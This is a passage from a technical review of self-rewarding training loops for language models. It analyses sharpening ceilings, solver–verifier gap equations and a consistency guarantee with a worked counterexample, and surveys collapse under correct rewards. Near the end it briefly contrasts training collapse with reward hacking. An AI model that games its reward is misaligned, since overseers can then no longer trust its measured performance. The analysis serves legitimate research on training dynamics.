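Real critics make both kinds of error. *Mind the Gap* reports that the gap falls close to zero after two or three rounds, which looks more like the second case. This is discouraging for bootstrapping, because a critic that kept pace with the policy would keep finding mistakes, and the gap would stay open. The answers also became less varied during training, and the chance that at least one of many attempts at a question was right went down.

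The relative gap grew with the computation used in pre-training, and small models showed no gap. On factual questions it was near zero, as the information argument would lead us to expect, because checking who won a tournament requires the same fact as answering the question. Larger models may therefore gain more at first, but the scaling result isn't evidence that they keep gaining for longer.

### Sharpening and its ceiling

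Huang and colleagues go further and prove how much sampling a loop needs to reach its target. In the version they analyse in detail, the self-reward is the log-probability of an answer under the seed model, and $y^\star(x)$ is the seed's most likely answer to prompt $x$. A trained model $\hat\pi$ counts as $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened if

$$\Pr_{x}\big[\hat\pi(y^\star(x) \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

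A sharpened model gives the seed model's most likely answer with probability at least $1-\delta$ on all but a share $\epsilon$ of prompts. This definition doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. If the seed's most likely answer is right on 70% of prompts, a perfectly sharpened model is also right on 70%, however long it trains. The same reasoning applies to any fixed self-reward, including a frozen critic's grades, with the top-rated answer in place of the most likely one. The majority-vote ceiling in mathematics is a special case.

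How much sampling it takes to get there depends on the coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

which is the average number of samples the seed model needs before it produces its own top answer once. An answer with a probability of 10% takes ten samples on average, and one with a probability of 0.1% takes a thousand. If half the prompts are of each kind, the coefficient is 505, so the hard prompts account for nearly all of the cost. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$. Filtering the samples and fine-tuning on the best ones comes close to this minimum.

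Reinforcement learning can sometimes reduce the number of samples needed by deliberately trying answers that the seed model rarely gives. In one simplified class of models, it needs exponentially fewer. But this exploration only makes the target easier to reach, and the target is still the answer the seed model rates highest.

The experiments suggest that coverage is often not the main obstacle. Every model Huang and colleagues tested almost always produced at least one right answer in 50 samples, though several of the tasks were multiple-choice or yes-or-no, where guessing would often be enough. Picking the right answer was harder. When they fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini on its most probable answer out of 50, accuracy rose by 19% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K relative to greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. Both figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they somewhat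 overstate the gain.

Choosing the most probable response can also make results worse. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 did worse as it chose from more samples, because the most probable responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning. Probability can also mislead when a right answer has many wordings. If a model puts 60% of its probability on the right answer but spreads it evenly over 600 wordings, each has 0.1%, so a wrong answer with a single wording at 2% is chosen instead. A majority vote counts all the wordings of an answer together, and in these experiments it generally improved results more than choosing by probability did.

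The reward in sharpening theory never changes, so the theory describes the frozen-critic run in the third of the five tests. It leaves open what an updated critic could add.

### When the verifier improves too

An updated critic needs a theory in which both abilities move. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, borrowed one from physics. They write $U_s$ for the model's uncertainty about the answer it gives and $U_v$ for its uncertainty about the answer it selects from several samples, where lower means more capable. Both fall at a rate that depends on the gap between them:

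$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx k\,(U_s - U_v) - b$$

Sun and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so the solver catches up with the verifier. The gap then shrinks exponentially, and the solver levels off at

$$U_{s,\infty} = \frac{\alpha\,U_{v,0} - \beta\,U_{s,0} + \alpha\,b/k}{\alpha - \beta}$$

Suppose $b = 0$, the solver starts at 1.0, and the verifier starts at 0.6. If the verifier never improves ($\beta = 0$), the solver stops at 0.6, the sharpening ceiling. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, they meet at 0.2. The bootstrapping comes entirely from the verifier's improvement, set by $\beta$, which takes the loop beyond what the seed verifier could deliver, though the loop still levels off.

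The equations imply that a solver that starts out worse can finish better. If the solver starts at 1.1 instead of 1.0, with the same verifier, the two meet at 0.1, because the verifier's progress depends only on the size of the gap between them. It's hard to believe that real models behave this way. Sun and colleagues call the approach phenomenological, meaning that they chose equations to describe the curves and did not derive them from how networks learn. The curves they measured do look exponential, but an exponential with a free starting point, rate and limit will fit most curves that change quickly and then level off.

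A more serious problem is that $U_v$ can fall without the critic getting any closer to an oracle, because training on selected answers makes the model more confident in them almost by definition. The equations also cannot produce a decline like those on Llama 3 and Mistral if the solver starts out behind the verifier.

Sun and colleagues' theory also predicts that a limited amount of outside data helps about equally whenever it arrives. The logic-puzzle results, a rough test of this prediction, don't match it. Gemma 3 4B reached 53.3% when the oracle's labels came in the second stage but 46.7% when they came in the first. However, the two stages used puzzles of different difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

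### A guarantee of consistency

The strongest positive claim comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, who offer what they call the first rigorous guarantees for repeated self-rewarding rounds. Their loop differs from the one that Yuan and colleagues built. The reward in round $t$ is

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

the log-probability that the current model gives its own answer. The model never reads an answer, applies a marking scheme or writes a verdict. The theorem is about a model that trains towards whatever it was already likely to write, and it doesn't cover a prompted critic at all.

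After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs of answers in each, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the theorem states that

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^\star(x) \mid x) \le 1 - \delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1 + (nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The left-hand side, the "error", is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. On the right, $\kappa_0$ is another name for the seed model's coverage coefficient. The bound shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so using four times as many pairs per round halves it. Only the term $B_T$ contains $\kappa_0$. This term shrinks exponentially from round to round, and Fu and colleagues conclude that the loop overcomes a poor seed model.

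The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The ideal result of each update lies within the class of models being trained, and training finds the best fit to its loss.
- In every round and on every prompt, the model gives its favourite answer a probability of at least $c$.
- The favourite is always more likely than the runner-up, by a factor of at least $e^\gamma$.
- The constant $\beta$, which ties each update to the previous model, is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$.
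- The prompts in every round come from the same distribution.

The second assumption undermines the main conclusion. Fu and colleagues define $c$ as the minimum over all rounds, including round 0. If the seed model gives every favourite answer a probability of at least $c$, then $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$. After even one round, the decaying term is therefore no larger than the constant term next to it, so all further rounds together can improve the bound by at most a factor of two. A weak seed also makes $c$ small and $A$ large, and $A$ never decays. Defining $c$ from the first round onwards would avoid this, but the theorem would then assume that the later models are confident, which is much of what it is supposed to prove.

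The bound is also very loose for answers of ordinary length. If each token of a 200-token answer has a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.0035%. Reducing even the constant term to 10% would then take more than a billion pairs per round, assuming $\gamma = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.5$ and hidden constants of 1. Yuan and colleagues used 3,964 in their first round.

Even a tight bound would not show whether the consistent model is correct. Suppose the seed model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and five other wrong answers 5% of the time each. With $\beta = 1$, an exact update on this reward squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one.

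| | Seed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common wrong answer | 40% | 54% | 63% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Right answer | 35% | 42% | 37% | 26% | 11% | 1% |

This run succeeds by the theorem's measure because the model ends up putting almost all its probability on its most likely answer. Accuracy rises in the first round, because the five rare answers disappear, and then collapses, so a researcher who stopped after one round would report an improvement.

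A model that converges to consistency is correct only where the seed's top answer was already right. Fu and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that the early rounds don't aim at "an external true preference". But they also describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The theorem doesn't prevent such amplification, and it happens in the example.

### Regression under a correct reward

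In their survey, Chen and colleagues conclude that a self-training loop can also get worse when the grades are right, because "optimization dynamics alone suffice". They base this on *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive-programming tasks. The reward was 1 if a program passed an automatic grader and 0 if it didn't. Training ran for ten consecutive campaigns of 20 steps, using REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes each sampled program more likely in proportion to its reward.

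The share of problems solved on the first attempt peaked within tens of steps and then fell, sometimes nearly to zero. In a single run, Gemma 3 4B peaked at 32.8% and ended at 0%. Chen and colleagues report that penalties for moving too far from the earlier model did not prevent the collapse. Their remedy, CARE, raised the 3B model's final average from 4.9% to 9.5% over five runs. The improvement is real (95% interval 0.4 to 8.9 points), but the result is still poor.

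The training optimized the same measure that fell, so a mismatch between reward and goal can't explain the fall. The grader is an oracle, so the experiment isn't a self-rewarding loop. But a self-rewarding loop uses the same kind of training and can fail in the same way, whatever the quality of its critic.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) describes one such failure. Between training steps 17 and 25, a coding agent based on Qwen3-30B-A3B went from nine turns per task to one. It had stopped running commands and was writing them out as text in its reply. Soon, nearly every group of attempts at a task contained only failures, so the reward provided almost no training signal. The remaining signal came mostly from the penalty for departing from the reference model, which had grown to 150 times its initial level. Over 29 logged steps, reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 in training and from 0.230 to 0.014 on held-out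 tasks.

The two rewards fell together, which distinguishes this kind of failure from reward hacking. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, lists several ways this can happen. In one, the model's outputs become nearly identical within 20 to 50 steps. In another, training looks stable for about 80 steps and then collapses suddenly because the learning rate stayed at its peak while the outputs were losing variety. To fix this, the guide suggests lowering the learning rate over time.

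So "suffice" fairly describes the results with these settings, but it isn't a general rule about self-training. *Beyond Binary* (2026, unrelated to the software-repair study with a similar title) compared rewards on programming tasks. Training on a learned reward model collapsed after about 190 steps, while two methods that based rewards on how the programs ran remained stable and kept improving.

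The critic's errors, rather than unstable training, caused the main collapses in self-rewarding loops. When Shafayat and colleagues replaced majority votes with true answers on the DAPO problems, the model kept improving past the point where the loop had collapsed. In the CREAM experiments, the Llama 2 model got worse when trained on its own labels and much better when trained on external ones.

### What the theories predict for the critic

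The accounts disagree most clearly about what an audit should find when it compares the critic with an oracle in every round.

| | On a fixed set of answers | On the policy's latest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generation–verification gap | No prediction | Discrimination falls, or the answers to each question become all right or all wrong |
| Sharpening with a frozen reward | Flat | The critic accepts nearly everything, and raw agreement approaches the policy's accuracy |
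| Solver–verifier equations | Rises and levels off with the policy, if confidence tracks correctness | Selecting among samples helps less each round |
| Log-probability guarantee | Successive critics agree more with each other, but agreement with the oracle can go either way | The same |
| Unstable training | Falls with the policy if they share weights, and stays flat if the critic is frozen | Can fall even when the policy trains on true rewards |

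For the sharpening row, raw agreement is misleading because it can rise without any change in the critic. If the policy ends up always giving the critic's top-rated answer, and 70% of those answers are right, critic and oracle agree 70% of the time. Agreement may have started at 55%, but the critic's discrimination is now zero and the judge–truth gap is at its maximum.

Only the solver–verifier equations predict the steady improvement in the critic that bootstrapping needs, and they do so because Sun and colleagues assumed it. Dividing one equation by the other also shows that the verifier's gain should be the same fraction, $\beta/\alpha$, of the solver's gain in every round. This would be easy to check by saving each round's model and plotting one gain against the other. A straight line would support the equations, while a critic that stalls as the policy keeps improving would count against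 them.
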